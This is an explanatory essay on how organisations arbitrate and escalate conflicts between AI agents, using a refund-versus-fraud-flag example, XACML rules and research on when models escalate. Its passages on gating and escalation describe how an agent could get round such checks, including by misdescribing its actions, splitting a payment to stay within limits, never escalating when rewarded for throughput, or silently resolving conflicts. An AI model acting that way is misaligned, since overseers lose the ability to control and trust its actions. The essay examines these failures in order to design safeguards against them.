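# Escalating conflicts between AI agents, and the stages by which organisations learn to govern them

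## How rules settle conflicts between agents, and which conflicts they leave open

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text, such as issuing refunds, reordering stock or changing network settings. An organisation that runs several agents usually gives each one its own job and limits. Sooner or later, two agents working within their limits propose actions that cannot both happen. Rules written beforehand can settle many of these conflicts. When no rule fits, or the organisation does not want to leave the stakes to a rule alone, the conflict goes to a person or body with more authority, a step called escalation. The decisions people make in these cases can later become rules, and some writers describe organisations as passing through stages of maturity as they learn to work this way.

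Much of the vocabulary comes from Aaron Sempf, who publishes the newsletter *Architecting Autonomy*. *The Arbitration Patterns* (Sempf, 2026) describes four ways for software to settle a conflict between agents. Sempf also announces an escalation architecture and a model of how governance matures there, but only paying subscribers can read those parts. Other readers have to piece them together from his later free essays.

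### Agents, their scopes and the layer that checks them

A governed agent is an AI system that can act, but only under rules it does not control. Software called the governance layer sits between the agents and the outside world, checks each proposed action against those rules, and permits, denies or escalates it. Sempf describes a deterministic engine, which always gives the same decision for the same inputs and runs separately from the agents. Both properties matter with language models, whose output can vary from one run to the next. The engine does not take an agent's arguments for an exception as input, however fluent they are.

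An agent's authority scope defines what it may decide. *Authority Graph Formalisation* (Sempf, 2026) gives a scope four parts: the type of decision, the entities it covers, the conditions under which it holds, and its limits. The wording must be precise enough for software to determine whether an action falls within the scope without anyone interpreting it at the time. Being able to do something does not give an agent the authority to do it. For example, an agent that holds the bank credentials may not pay anyone unless a scope covers the payment. The holder of a scope can sometimes delegate it, but delegation can only narrow the scope.

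A domain is a group of scopes that people designed together under one set of rules. In a company, it often matches a department. When agents from two domains meet, an agreed rule called a composition contract determines which domain's decision counts. The contract also lists what each domain keeps under its own control, as well as the invariants, which are conditions that no rule, contract or earlier decision may override.

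Take an invented online retailer with two agents.

| | Refund agent (payments domain) | Fraud agent (fraud domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Issue a refund | Allow or block an outgoing payment |
| Entities | Orders placed in the online shop | All customer accounts |
| Conditions | The customer has returned the goods | The account carries a fraud flag |
| Limits | Up to £5,000 | None on the amount |

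On Tuesday the refund agent proposes to repay £4,800 to a customer who has returned a camera. The law requires the retailer to repay the customer by the end of that day. But the customer's account has had a fraud flag since Monday evening, and the fraud domain's rules forbid any payment to a flagged account until somebody clears the flag. The two requirements conflict even though neither agent has malfunctioned or overstepped its scope.

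### Four arbitration patterns

Arbitration means settling a conflict automatically by rules fixed in advance. Each of Sempf's four patterns handles a different kind of conflict and records the engine's decision.

Scope-based arbitration applies when two scopes in the same domain both cover the proposed action. The engine counts the conditions and limits in each scope and follows the decision of the one with more, on the legal principle that a specific statute takes precedence over a general law. For example, the payments domain might have one scope for all refunds up to £5,000 and another for refunds up to £1,000, within thirty days, on furniture that arrived damaged. The furniture scope would govern a refund for a broken chair. Sempf expects this pattern to resolve many conflicts because overlaps often pair a broad scope with a narrow one, but he does not give a count. The pattern cannot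 resolve the conflict over the £4,800 refund because it works only within a single domain, and the two agents belong to different ones.

Priority arbitration applies when two valid decisions contradict each other, one Permit and one Deny. The engine reads a field in the composition contract that names the governing domain for that class of interaction, and returns that domain's decision. Priority can vary by class, so one domain may have priority on transaction limits and the other on data handling. For example, the engine blocks the refund if the retailer's contract puts the fraud domain first for payments to flagged accounts, but allows it if the contract puts the payments domain first when a legal deadline is about to pass.

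Under conjunction arbitration, each domain again makes one decision, and the action proceeds only if both permit it. Sempf makes this the default for domains that have not agreed to defer to each other, and he accepts the lower throughput. Under this rule, the £4,800 stays where it is. The contract's author chooses between priority and conjunction at design time, and may use different rules for different classes of interaction within one contract.

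State-aware arbitration deals with facts that the written scopes do not contain, such as whether the fraud flag is still current. The engine receives the facts for a decision, each with a signal that shows whether the system supplying it has confirmed the value. If any value is unconfirmed, the engine halts. It makes this check before it tries any other pattern, although Sempf lists it last. The engine reads only the signals and has no rules specific to fraud or refunds. This keeps it simple but makes it depend heavily on the supplying systems. A stale flag passes the check if the fraud system marks it as confirmed, and an unconfirmed delivery address can halt a refund for which the address is irrelevant.

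According to Sempf, a Python package called Agent Fabric implements all four patterns, and they are in deployment.

### The same choices in an access-control standard

Security engineers faced much of this problem before language-model agents existed. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), published by the technical standards consortium OASIS, defines a standard language for rules about who may do what to which resource. In an XACML system, a decision point evaluates the policies, and an enforcement point guards the resource and carries out the decision.

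The decision point returns one of four results. Permit allows the request, and Deny refuses it. NotApplicable means that it found no policy matching the request. Indeterminate means that it could not reach a decision, for instance because a fact was missing or a policy contained an error. While evaluating policies, the decision point also tracks whether a failed policy could have returned only Deny, only Permit, or either if the error had not occurred.

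When several policies apply to one request, an XACML combining algorithm merges their results. Sempf equates his priority pattern with first-applicable, which checks the policies in their listed order and returns the first Permit or Deny, or Indeterminate if it meets an error first. He equates conjunction with deny-overrides, under which a single Deny makes the result Deny. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any policy does and Deny otherwise. Only-one-applicable treats any overlap as a fault and returns Indeterminate whenever more than one policy applies, even if the policies would agree. This makes it the XACML algorithm closest to an instruction to ask somebody.

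The next table assumes that the payments domain permits the refund. It gives the combined result for each possible result from the fraud domain.

| Fraud domain's result | First-applicable (fraud listed first) | Deny-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Conjunction as Sempf defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Proceeds |
| Deny | Deny | Deny | Permit | Blocked |
| NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Blocked |
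| Indeterminate (could only have been Deny) | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Permit | Blocked |
| Indeterminate (could only have been Permit) | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Blocked |

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is a draft that carries XACML's model over to formats other than XML. It keeps the four results and these three algorithms, so the comparison should hold for it too.

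Sempf overstates the case in claiming that no existing access-control model treats composition across domains as a central concern, and that none diagnoses overlaps. The ACAL draft opens its account of combining policies with such a case, in which the owner of personal information sets some of the rules for disclosure and the company that holds the information sets others. *Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) described a tool that analysed conflicts arising from overlaps between domains. The new element in Sempf's design seems to be the contract, in which two domains agree beforehand how to settle each class of conflict between them.

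### Testing the patterns

Counting constraints does not establish which scope is narrower. Suppose the payments domain has a scope for refunds on orders placed in 2026, paid by card, delivered in the UK and worth less than £5,000. This scope has four constraints and may cover a hundred thousand orders. A second scope, for refunds to one named corporate customer, has one constraint and covers one account. Most people would call the second scope more specific, but the engine picks the first because it has more constraints.

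The count goes wrong because specificity is a relation between sets of actions. One scope is narrower than another when every action it covers also falls under the other. Adding a condition to a scope can only shrink it or leave it unchanged, so the count is right when one scope has all the conditions of the other plus some more. In other cases, a higher count doesn't show that a scope is narrower. If the corporate customer also has orders from 2025, neither scope contains the other, and specificity can't settle the conflict. The count still picks a rule unless there is a tie. Rule-writers can also raise a rule's count by adding conditions that exclude nothing, such as a limit of £10,000 next to a limit of £5,000. A safer engine would test whether one scope contains the other, and would report the conflict as unsettled if neither does.

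The dispute over whether the specific rule should win at all is older. *Precedence*, a lecture slide from Imperial College London, compares that rule with one under which prohibitions win. It calls letting the specific rule win "possibly more intuitive in many situations", but notes that revoking somebody's access requires prohibitions to take precedence. If prohibitions always win, however, nobody can write a permission as an exception to a prohibition. For the retailer, that would rule out a clause such as "no payments to flagged accounts, except refunds due by law today".

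Conjunction and deny-overrides give different results in the third row of the table, although Sempf equates them. He defines conjunction as the explicit consent of every domain involved, whereas deny-overrides requires only that no domain issue a Deny. If the payments domain permits a payment and the fraud domain has no rule about it, deny-overrides lets the payment through and conjunction blocks it.

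This gap can arise by accident. Suppose the fraud domain's only rule denies payments to flagged accounts. An account is flagged, but a fault in the data feed keeps the flag from reaching the decision point. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty set of values, which matches nothing, so the rule evaluates to NotApplicable. Deny-overrides then returns Permit, and the retailer pays a flagged account. OASIS warns of this in its security notes, giving the example of a policy that grants access to everyone except credit risks when the system does not know who is a credit risk. Rewriting the rule to permit only clear accounts does not solve the problem by itself. If the lookup fails with an error, the fraud domain returns an Indeterminate that could only have been Permit, and deny-overrides ignores it if another policy permits.

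The standard allows two repairs. The policy author can wrap each domain's policies separately in deny-unless-permit, which turns any result other than Permit into a Deny, and then combine the domains with deny-overrides. The wrapping must be separate because a single deny-unless-permit across both domains lets the payments domain's Permit override the fraud domain's Deny. Alternatively, the policy author can use on-permit-apply-second, an optional algorithm in OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014). With two policies, the second decides the result only if the first returns Permit, so the result can be Permit only if both policies permit. OASIS intended the algorithm for attaching a condition to a policy, but it can also require approval from both domains, provided that the enforcement point blocks every result other than Permit.

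### Why a denial can leave the conflict standing

The standard calls an enforcement point deny-biased if it grants access on a Permit and refuses it on any other result. OASIS also recommends writing policies so that a request no rule covers returns Deny. With both in place, every request gets an answer. Neither measure catches the missing fraud flag or the failed lookup if deny-overrides has already returned a Permit despite the gap, because the enforcement point receives only the combined result. For access to files, refusing in case of doubt is sound, because a person wrongly refused can ask again but nobody can undo a disclosure.

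If the engine denies the refund, the retailer misses the midnight deadline and breaks the law. Doing nothing is therefore neither safe nor lawful in this case, though the reasoning assumes it is both. The denial determines what happens to the money, but not which of the two rules should have taken priority.

An XACML decision covers only whether an action may take place, so it does not account for a duty to perform the action. The standard uses "obligation" in a different sense, for an operation that the enforcement point must carry out together with a decision. The standard does not define escalation, but it leaves room for it. A policy can attach to a Deny decision an obligation to notify a member of staff, and the standard expressly allows a deny-biased enforcement point to consult a further decision point.

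Lupu and Sloman worked with a richer set of policies. An authorisation policy states what a manager (in their systems, a person or a program) is permitted or forbidden to do. An obligation policy states what the manager must or must not do. Moffett and Sloman (1993), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, had already related conflicts between policies to deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. Another slide from Imperial, *Modality Conflicts*, lists three clashes that can arise when two policies overlap in who acts, on what, and how:

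- one policy requires an action and another requires refraining from it;
- one policy permits an action and another forbids it;
- one policy requires an action and another forbids it.

The list excludes a permission paired with a duty to refrain, because an agent that refrains complies with both. Software can find all three clashes by comparing the policies, without any information about their purpose.

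The refund belongs to the last kind. The retailer breaks the prohibition if the refund agent pays and the duty if it does not. Applying deny-overrides turns the case into the middle kind, a permission against a prohibition, which a denial can properly settle. The engine then records a routine refusal and omits the legal duty.

### Negotiation as an alternative

All the rules so far either allow an action or stop it. Agents that bargain with each other can settle on something in between. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, tried such bargaining on a simulated power grid at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

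The test system had two diesel generators, three solar units and two batteries. Two agents, both running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, controlled the same equipment. The cost agent sought the cheapest supply. In the hour studied, the nineteenth of the day, that meant running the generators at 0.6 megawatts and discharging the batteries at about 0.34 megawatts. The resilience agent sought to build up reserves, which meant using no diesel and charging the batteries at about 0.34 megawatts. The researchers started the batteries half full so that the agents would disagree about both the generators and the batteries. They ran 20 trials in each of three modes.

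In bilateral negotiation the agents exchanged offers directly. In structured mediation a third agent collected the offers and proposed compromises. In the procedural mode a fixed formula took the mediator's place. Each round it computed a weighted average of the proposals,

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i w_{i,k}\, x_{i,k}}{\sum_i w_{i,k}}, \qquad w_{i,k} = \frac{d(x_{i,0},\, c_{k-1})}{d(x_{i,k},\, c_{k-1})}$$

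where $x_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s proposal in round $k$, $c_{k-1}$ is the previous average and $d$ is the distance between two proposals. All weights start at 1. An agent whose opening position lay 10 units from the average and whose latest lies 5 units away has a weight of 2, so giving ground earns influence over the result. Neither agent had to reveal its objective.

Poudel and colleagues scored each outcome from 0 (worst for an agent) to 1 (best), and compared the three modes with splitting the difference between the opening proposals.

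| Mode | Cost agent's mean score | Resilience agent's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Splitting the difference | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every mode beat the simple split for both agents, although mediation did so only slightly for the cost agent. A permit-or-deny rule could not have produced this gain, since it would have given the hour to one agent or the other. Bilateral negotiation reached the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where neither agent can gain unless the other loses, but its outcomes varied a good deal from trial to trial, and the researchers judged them less fair. More structure made the outcomes steadier and fairer but moved them away from the front. The finding on fairness rests on the spread of individual trials, not on the mean scores, where the gap between the two agents is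 0.07 for bilateral negotiation and for the procedural mode, and 0.12 for mediation.

Negotiation also needs a rule, fixed in advance, in case it fails, as one trial that Poudel and colleagues describe in detail shows. Direct negotiation ended after five rounds with no diesel and a modest discharge from the batteries, and mediation ended after nine. The procedural run reached its limit of ten rounds without agreement. The resilience agent had cut its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02 and would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The formula's last average then took effect as the default.

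The evidence covers one simulated hour, synthetic data and a single language model. More important for the retailer, the grid agents were dividing quantities, such as a battery's output, and compliance with a statute cannot be divided. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, a draft they submitted to the Internet's main standards body. They call two demands a hard contradiction if nothing could satisfy both, as when one instruction caps a mobile cell's throughput below 5 megabits per second and another requires more than 8. For these they recommend refusing the demand, returning it to whoever made it, or applying a rule of precedence. Two demands are a soft contradiction if meeting one only makes the other harder to meet, as with more bandwidth and lower cost, and negotiation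 is one of the methods that suit these. Janz and colleagues add that arbitration by fixed priority is dependable and easy to follow but scales badly to many agents with conflicting preferences.

Bargaining might still produce an option for the refund that no rule contains. For example, the agents could propose paying the £4,800 into a holding account until somebody checks the customer's identity. Deciding whether that would legally count as repayment is outside both agents' scopes. Janz and colleagues would have agents negotiate within permissions and prohibitions that they cannot bargain away, but in the retailer's case those fixed rules contradict each other.

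### What the rules leave open

Some conflicts remain because no rule applies. For example, the retailer may begin to offer refunds as vouchers when neither domain has a rule about vouchers. In other cases, each domain has a rule, but the composition contract has no entry for this class of interaction. A default denial still gives an answer in these cases, even though nobody at the retailer considered the question. Janz and colleagues assume that no set of rules covers every situation in advance.

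Some conflicts stay open because the engine is missing a fact, which a ruling would not supply. In XACML, an Indeterminate result can list the missing attributes, and the enforcement point may resubmit the request with their values filled in. If the fraud system can confirm by noon that Monday's flag was a false alarm, the conflict disappears. A person has to step in only if no system can establish the fact before the deadline.

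The retailer's problem is a conflict between a duty and a prohibition, which remains even when all the facts are certain and every rule is in force. A priority clause can decide which rule prevails, but the retailer still breaches the other. The choice may be easy when an internal fraud rule conflicts with a statute. It is much harder if the fraud rule also implements a law, because then nobody inside the company has the authority to waive either rule, and the company has to decide how to limit the damage and answer for it afterwards.

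Priorities can also run in a circle. Suppose the retailer has a third domain, compliance, and three contracts, each between two domains. On questions of risk, fraud has priority over payments. On transaction limits, payments has priority over compliance. On legal duties, compliance has priority over fraud. Each contract is sensible, and Sempf himself gives fraud's priority on risk and compliance's priority on regulation as examples. The £4,800 refund touches all three subjects, because the account is flagged, the amount is close to the £5,000 limit and the deadline is a legal one. Fraud denies it. Payments and compliance permit it. An engine that applies the contracts one after another, with the winner of each comparison going on to meet the remaining domain, gets a result that depends on where it starts:

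| Contract applied first | Winner | Next comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and payments | Fraud (Deny) | Compliance beats fraud | Permit |
| Compliance and fraud | Compliance (Permit) | Payments beats compliance | Permit |
| Payments and compliance | Payments (Permit) | Fraud beats payments | Deny |

The engine is deterministic in all three cases, but the outcome is still arbitrary. Contracts between pairs of domains can create a circle of priorities, which is impossible in a single ordered list such as the one first-applicable uses. If someone gathers all the contracts in one place, software can check the priorities for circles before they take effect. Breaking the circle requires a person or body with authority over all three domains.

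Janz and colleagues describe conflicts that, unlike the cases so far, show no sign of a problem in the rules or the data. In their main example, an operator raises the capacity of a reserved slice of a mobile network. One control loop takes radio resources from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, another needs seconds to minutes to reroute the traffic, and a third is already admitting users up to the new quota. Each loop is correct by its own specification, but the neighbouring slice briefly misses its latency target. Inspecting the individual requests would reveal nothing wrong, and arbitration never starts because no engine receives conflicting decisions. Detecting such cases is part of the wider problem of who or what decides that a conflict needs a human.

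The last group consists of conflicts that the rules could settle but that people choose to decide themselves. Janz and colleagues advise human review of any resolution with operationally significant consequences, even when the rule behind it is clear. The retailer's contract may well put fraud first for flagged accounts, which would let the engine refuse the refund in milliseconds. But the retailer may still want a person to review the case before it knowingly misses a legal deadline or refuses a customer more than a set sum. The contract has to include that review as a separate condition. Otherwise the engine will apply the priority clause, and the retailer may not learn of the case until the customer complains.

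## Who decides that a case must be escalated

If the retailer wants a person to review the £4,800 refund before midnight, something has to stop the refund agent and escalate the case. Some designs let the agent itself decide when to do this, some use a confidence score, and others leave the decision to the governance layer. What happens to the refund depends on the design.

To ask for help, an agent must notice a problem, judge that it cannot solve it by looking further, and ask somebody who can. The refund agent sees returned goods, a valid order and a legal deadline. If its instructions don't mention fraud flags, because those belong to another domain, it has no reason to ask and proposes the payment.

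With a confidence threshold, the agent or a second model that checks its work estimates the probability that a decision is correct, and software escalates the decision if the estimate falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. The refund agent may be 99% confident that the retailer owes the customer the money, and the fraud agent 99% confident that the account carries a flag. Both are right, and because both scores are above 90%, the software escalates neither decision.

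The governance layer obtains a decision from each domain and checks the composition contract for an entry that resolves a conflict between a Permit and a Deny. If it finds none, it suspends the payment and sends the case to an adjudicator, the person or body that decides escalated cases. The layer can detect the conflict over the refund because it receives both domains' decisions, whereas neither agent receives both.

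### Certainty and authority

Sempf argues in *The Escalation Trap* that deciding when to escalate is itself an exercise of authority. Whether a system handles a case alone or passes it on, it has decided the limits of its own powers. He therefore wants the escalation mechanism to have written terms, like any other governed component. These would state what it may decide, under what conditions, who granted the authority and when it expires, details that a confidence threshold usually lacks.

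Sempf's main objection to confidence thresholds is that confidence is different from authority. A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be correct, while a scope sets out what the agent may decide. An agent with a £5,000 limit may conclude correctly, and with high confidence, that a customer should get £6,000 back. Another agent may have low confidence that a blurred photograph shows the right item in a £30 claim, although its scope allows it to decide. A threshold would let the £6,000 payment through and stop the £30 one. Sempf grants that confidence and authority are correlated, since a model's confidence may be low because the case falls outside its scope. He also calls thresholds a pragmatic start that a team can deploy in an afternoon, but he opposes stopping there.

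Many teams sort actions by risk instead of using a single cut-off. They require human approval for irreversible actions and audit recoverable ones afterwards. Sempf prefers this approach, but he asks who assigns each action to its risk tier. If the agent does, it still decides which of its own actions need approval.

He describes three ways in which escalation fails:

- **Saturation.** The system escalates too much, reviewers start approving in batches without reading, and somebody raises the bar for escalation to shorten the queue. Fewer cases now reach a person. The system's authority has grown, although nobody decided that it should.
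- **Selection bias.** The criteria date from the launch, and the system has since met new kinds of decision that they don't match. It handles these alone. Sempf thinks this the most insidious failure, because the old kinds of case still arrive in the queue and nothing looks wrong.
- **Avoidance.** An automatic decision takes milliseconds and an escalation takes minutes, hours or days. A team that optimises for throughput, or that trains an agent with rewards for completed actions, pushes it towards never escalating.

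Sempf cites a practitioner's account of batch approvals and two older works on automation as support, but gives no figures for how often each failure occurs.

He proposes that the governance layer, rather than the agent, decide when to escalate. It would do so when no rule covers the kind of interaction, when it cannot confirm the facts on which authority depends, or when two domains reach incompatible results. Escalating when no rule applies is meant to correct selection bias, and halting when facts are unconfirmed to correct avoidance. On saturation, he argues that a high volume of cases cannot weaken a boundary that does not depend on people working through a queue.

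The strongest part of Sempf's argument in *Governance at Machine Speed* is the case for putting the check outside the agent. Sempf takes the idea from the reference monitor, a security mechanism that J. P. Anderson defined in 1972. Every request must pass through the monitor, the programs it governs cannot alter it, and it is small enough for people to analyse. Sempf expects governance failures to come from any actions that bypass the check.

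### What a badly written scope hides

A governance layer recognises only what its scopes describe. Suppose the retailer starts issuing refunds as vouchers, and its engineers save time by reusing the refund tool. Each voucher then reaches the engine labelled as a refund, so the refund scope covers it, the engine permits it, and the trigger for missing rules never fires. This is selection bias again, even though the engine is deterministic and works as designed. Sempf points out that nobody can monitor for missed escalations without knowing which cases should have been escalated. He relies on the scope definition to supply that knowledge, which it does only if whoever wrote it foresaw the case.

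The agent's description of its action is another weak point. *Governance at Machine Speed* outlines an implementation in which the agent generates a structured statement of what it intends to do and the gate checks it. Running the agent and the gate as separate processes keeps the agent from altering the gate, but not from describing an action wrongly. An agent could report goods as returned while they are still in the post. It could also split a £9,600 refund into two of £4,800, each within its limit. The retailer can guard against these problems by checking returns in its warehouse system and capping refunds per customer per day, but someone has to anticipate each gap first.

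Sempf's distinction between denying and escalating also needs refining. The layer denies an action outside the scope and escalates one that the scope does not cover. But if authority exists only where a scope grants it, an action that no scope covers is also outside every scope, so a layer that denies by default would refuse it without escalating it. One workable approach is to deny a proposed action if the rules mention its type and the action breaks their terms, and to escalate it if no rule mentions its type.

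The layer could already use XACML's four results to distinguish a missing rule, a missing fact and a clash between domains, as long as it reads each domain's result before a combining algorithm merges them.

Moving the decision does not shorten the queue either. A layer that halts on every unconfirmed fact may send people more cases than a threshold did, and somebody then widens the scopes to reduce the load. Sempf's design helps if the company treats every change of scope as a grant of authority that someone must approve, whereas lowering a threshold from 90% to 85% in a configuration file can pass as routine maintenance.

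To find the cases that scopes hide, the retailer has to review actions the engine permitted. It could draw a sample each week and ask people which actions should have been escalated. Sempf rejects sampling as a substitute for checks before execution because sampling finds failures after they occur. That is a fair objection to relying on samples alone, but a check before execution cannot reveal a case that its own rules misdescribe.

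### When a review is worth its cost

An adjudicator's time costs money, so not every doubtful case within an agent's scope deserves review. Engineers faced the same question in pattern recognition, where a system that reads characters may decline to classify a smudged one. Chow (1970) described the best rule for declining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates it, the system should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from abstaining.

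Later research on learning to defer has the classifier pass cases to a human expert, who can also be wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, $q$ the chance that the adjudicator's decision is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong decision and $c$ the cost of review and delay. Acting automatically costs $pL$ on average. Escalating costs $c + qL$. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

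$$pL > c + qL, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad (p-q)L > c.$$

Suppose the refund agent errs in 4% of cases of a certain kind, an adjudicator errs in 1% of them, and a review costs £20. If a mistake would cost the retailer £5,000, review prevents an expected loss of £150 (3% of £5,000) and is well worth £20. If a mistake would cost £500, review prevents an expected loss of only £15, so the retailer should let the agent decide. Review breaks even when a mistake would cost about £667.

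By the same rule, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right falls below $1 - q - c/L$. This threshold is 98.6% for the £5,000 loss and 95% for the £500 loss, so no single threshold suits both. If adjudicators err as often as the agent, as overloaded ones might, review is not worth paying for at any size of loss.

An agent must escalate a case outside its scope even when the cost rule favours deciding it without review. Suppose the agent's error rate on cases like the £6,000 refund is 0.1%. The adjudicator errs more often, so review would make the expected result £54 worse even before its £20 cost. The agent still has no authority to pay the refund. The retailer set the limit to keep somebody answerable for large payments, and the agent's accuracy doesn't change who is answerable.

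Nobody can apply the cost rule to the flagged account until somebody decides whether the fraud rule or the legal duty takes priority. Until then, there is no agreed right answer, so $p$ has no value.

The next table applies the triggers to four refunds, with $q$ and $c$ as before and the possible loss equal to the refund.

| Refund | Confidence threshold of 90% | Scope test | Cost rule | Scope test, then cost rule |
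|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30, blurred photograph, agent 80% sure | Escalate | Within scope | Review worth £5.70: act | Proceeds |
| £4,900, ordinary account, agent 96% sure | Act | Within scope | Review worth £147: escalate | Escalated |
| £6,000, agent 99.9% sure | Act | Over the limit | Review worth less than nothing: act | Denied, or escalated if a rule provides for it |
| £4,800, flagged account, agent 99% sure | Act | Two domains conflict | Does not apply | Escalated |

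All of this assumes that somebody knows $p$. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. The cost of a consistent bias is easy to calculate. If an agent reports 99% confidence when it is right 96% of the time, its reported confidence exceeds the 98.6% threshold for the £5,000 loss, so it acts without a review. Each such decision costs the retailer £130 more on average than a review would have.

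DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how well language models make this choice. They gave eight models tasks built from recorded human decisions, such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, saw its own answer, and then chose to act on it or escalate. In one condition, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical predictor for cases of that kind. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% to over 100%, where a figure over 100% means that the model would still escalate more than half the time at perfect accuracy, according to the estimate. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

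When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating 80% accuracy when the actual figure was 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some toxic comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the choices by telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, but this raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. Further training on worked cost calculations brought it to almost 100%, even on a dataset not used in training. But in the training examples and the main test, the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the score fell to about 84% because the model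 made one up. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic, and the difficulty is in estimating $p$. The retailer would do better to measure error rates from audited past decisions of each kind than to ask the agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule also assumes that the human is always right, which makes escalation look better than it is. Under that assumption, $q$ is zero and the £500 case above would break even exactly.

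*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work in progress. A weaker model keeps updating its estimate of the probability that it will eventually succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when that is likely to give a better result. The paper proves that the method's success depends on how well calibrated these estimates are, and a simulation shows the method failing when calibration is poor. It does not establish whether the signals from current models are good enough. Unless the retailer has given the stronger model a wider scope, it has no more right to approve the £6,000 than the weaker one.

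### Two published designs

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system for decisions such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to authorise treatment. The system puts every case into one of four tiers. Decisions in the *auto* and *spot_check* tiers take effect, but those in *spot_check* also enter a queue from which people sample 10%. The *gate* and *hold* tiers both suspend the case, and a case in *gate* stays suspended until a reviewer approves it.

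A step called *govern* reads the record of the case and sets the tier, which then stays fixed. It can raise the tier above the default for that domain but never lower it, so the default is the only guaranteed minimum. Seck sets the default to *auto*, the lowest tier, so *govern* can choose any of the four. An insurer that wanted a guarantee for its riskiest cases would have to start them at *gate*.

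Software computes some of the evidence behind the tier, such as the share of required sources that returned data and the share of applicable rules that the system checked. The language model's ratings of its own reasoning count for 40%, and further flags mark inconsistencies between steps. Since *govern* is itself a call to a language model, Sempf's question about who assigns the tier still applies in part.

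Seck tested the system on 11 appeals and compared it with two common ways of prompting a model to work through a problem in steps. He reports 10 correct verdicts for his system and 6 and 5 for the others, but his case-by-case results show 9, 5 and 4. He stresses that both of his system's mistakes went to *gate*, so neither would have taken effect without review. This is less impressive given that the system suspended 7 of the 11 cases. Seven cases picked at random would have included both mistakes 38% of the time. The prompts for the other two systems offered four verdicts and no review tier, so every mistake they made counted as silent.

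In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) leave the decision to the agent. Before each consequential action, the agent reads the rules that apply, reasons about them in writing, and then proceeds, changes its plan or escalates. It escalates if a rule forbids the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if it is uncertain whether the rules allow the action. They argue that an agent which understands the purpose of a rule can apply it to situations the rule-writer never foresaw, as a good employee would. This is a serious argument against relying on scopes alone, given how much a scope can miss. However, their example does not demonstrate this ability, because the agent declined to contact an unverified supplier when one of its rules explicitly limited contact to verified ones.

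Bandara and colleagues ran four scenarios from a supermarket supply chain ten times each, with varied wording, and counted 38 correct decisions out of 40. They report that all 19 escalations were justified, but 20 runs called for escalation, so the agent missed one. In that run, the agent wanted to place a $45,000 order, and a rule required human approval above $10,000. The agent retrieved the right rules and recognised the tension, but still reached the wrong conclusion. A line of ordinary code comparing the two amounts would have flagged all ten runs of that scenario. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic check where an application needs certainty.

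Their triggers could also send people too many cases to review. One rule requires human confirmation for every purchase order because it treats orders as irreversible, so the $10,000 limit is redundant and even a $12 order goes to a manager. Escalating forbidden actions would also create too many cases if an agent kept proposing them, whereas Sempf's layer would deny them without escalating.

### Whether models raise the conflicts they meet

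A model can recognise a conflict without mentioning it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as emails and travel plans, and added requirements that contradicted existing ones. For example, an email might have to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. The better models did well when asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 score of 91.5% and Claude-4.5-Sonnet 87.3%. F1 combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real.

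The researchers then simply gave the models the tasks. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o wrote its answer without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the best of the group, mentioned them in 45%. It asked the user what to do in 36% of cases, and in 9% it chose a resolution and said so. When models didn't mention a conflict, they tended to follow whichever requirement came later in the text. If an agent receives two contradictory instructions, their order may therefore determine which one it follows, without anyone knowing that they conflicted.

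The models asked much more often when told to look for conflicts and ask about them. GPT-4o then asked in 96% of cases with a single conflict, but also in 40% of cases with none. If 5% of the retailer's cases contained a real conflict, an agent with those rates would correctly escalate about 48 of every 1,000 cases and falsely escalate 380, so only about one escalation in nine would be genuine. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates will have changed, but newer tests also show a trade-off between staying silent and raising false alarms.

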